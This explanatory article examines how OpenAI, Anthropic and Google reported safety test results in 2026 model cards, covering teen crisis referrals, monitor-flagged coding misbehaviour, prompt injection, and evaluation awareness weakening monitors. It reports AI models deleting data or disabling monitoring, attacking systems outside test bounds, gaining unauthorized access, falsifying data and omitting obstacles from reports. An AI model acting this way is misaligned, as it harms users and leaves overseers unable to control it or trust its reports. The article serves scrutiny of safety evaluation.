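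An outside test published in October illustrates the second point. Researchers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Clinical reviewers judged much of the crisis content sound. But across the mental health conditions tested, the chatbot failed to make more than one in four of the referrals to professional help that the institute considered necessary (Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*).

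A failure rate above 25 percent and one of 1.3 percent can both be right if the first counts responses without a referral and the second counts responses that break OpenAI's rules. A harmless response can still leave out the hotline number. How much a referral proves is also debatable because, as Platformer points out, people can easily ignore it.

OpenAI disputes the institute's findings and told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. This could explain why parents received so few alerts, but it seems less likely to explain why referrals were missing from the chatbot's replies. The institute gets some of its funding from the AI industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, so bias against OpenAI isn't an obvious explanation for its findings.

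### Thirty-four serious flags

The Astra card is much more informative about agents that write code. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an AI monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, and Sol received 73. Neither model received any flags at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

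Readers can use these counts to do their own calculations. Astra's rate is about 6 in 10,000 tasks, with an interval of roughly 4 to 9. That is 53 percent lower than Sol's rate, but allowing for chance, the reduction could be from about 30 to 70 percent. For level 4, the upper limit is about 1 in 18,000 tasks of this kind, assuming the monitor would have caught such an action.

That condition matters because the monitor judged the models' written reasoning, which reveals less about Astra's misbehavior than about Sol's. If the monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's serious actions but only 42 percent of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely for actions as conspicuous as deleting data, but a smaller drop could explain part of the improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared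 with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, the reduction was still about 57 percent, so evaluation awareness doesn't seem to explain the result.

The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, whose work may differ from customers' work, and the company says the results are more useful for judging internal risk.

### What reports from three companies give

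Even within one card, the detail varies from result to result, so it makes more sense to compare individual results than whole documents. These come from reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published between July and October 2026:

| Result | Counted against | Cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: serious misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra | Coding tasks | 54,218 replayed staff tasks | 34 |
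| OpenAI: prompt injection against GPT-6 Astra | Attacks, with up to 15 attempts each | 1,810 difficult attacks | 8.5% |
| OpenAI: self-harm simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | Responses | Number not stated | 9.9% |
| OpenAI: forecast of harassing answers, GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers | Replayed user conversations | 8.6 per 100,000 |
| Anthropic: unauthorized access to real systems | Transcripts | About 481 million | 4 |
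| Google: shortcuts a model took without mentioning them | Shortcuts | One small training run | 36.4% |

Readers can't rank the three companies from this table. Google's 36.4 percent describes an experiment, not a product, while Anthropic's four incidents are the only failures in the table that affected real outside systems. Those four incidents shared a cause, so treating them as independent would make the rate look better established than it is.

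OpenAI gives 95 percent intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It gives no interval for a test in realistic workplace software, where Astra's rate of destructive actions was 0.0 percent. The card also omits the number of tasks in that test, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on that rate.

The same workplace test does separate the failures by type. With the default instructions about when to ask for confirmation, Astra's rate was 4.3 percent for unauthorized transactions, 4.5 percent for data leaks, and 3.0 percent for unwanted outcomes overall. A company that wanted an agent to handle payments would learn more from the transaction rate than from the overall rate. These rates, too, come from deliberately difficult tasks.

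The Astra card reports outside testers' results as counts out of total runs, which makes them easier to judge. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges and found that it attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Either rate alone would be misleading, because a user may not think to add the instruction. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in its reasoning, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

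OpenAI says in its November card for GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. It also says it adjusted the models' refusals after seeing weaker resistance to jailbreaks. These admissions are useful, but the quoted passages don't give the size of either change, which a reader would need to decide whether to check the agent's work more often.

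### Do the published rates hide tail harms?

They often do in these documents, though mostly without outright concealment. The companies do keep some evidence internal, such as the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. OpenAI also keeps an internal report on its safeguards and explains that some of the details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold how a filter works or which attacks still get past it, but not the number of conversations in a self-harm test, which would help nobody cause harm.

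Companies may also regard each model's traffic as commercially sensitive, and they have to protect the privacy of people who talk to a chatbot about suicide. Neither concern rules out rounded totals. A range such as "between 1 and 3 billion answers a week" would reveal little to competitors but let readers convert a rate into a count.

More often, the companies have disclosed the problem where few readers will find it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehavior, while the figures themselves, 34 and 73, appear only deep in the full card. Readers can see that self-harm failures tripled in August only if they subtract the percentages in a table from 100.

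Averages can hide rare cases even more thoroughly. HealthBench, a public test whose results appear in OpenAI's cards, has 5,000 health conversations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 of them as mental health conversations, of which 4.5 percent (about 15) involved a suicidal crisis and 0.9 percent (three) involved psychosis. A model that went from perfect to useless on all three psychosis conversations would lose at most 0.06 percentage points on the whole test. The test is public, but a reader would have to sort through all 5,000 conversations to notice how few involve a suicidal crisis or psychosis.

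Nobody seems to have measured the most important harms. OpenAI's self-harm test uses simulated users, who can't be hurt, so it can only show what the model wrote. None of these reports estimates how often a bad response contributes to an injury or a death, and the companies may not know, because they rarely learn what happens to a user after a conversation ends. Finding out would take follow-up studies with consenting users, probably run with health services. Publishing more results from the companies' existing tests would not be enough.

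Most of the documents examined here come from OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about the industry. They are also weak evidence that concealment is rare, because a harm that a company successfully concealed would not appear in them.
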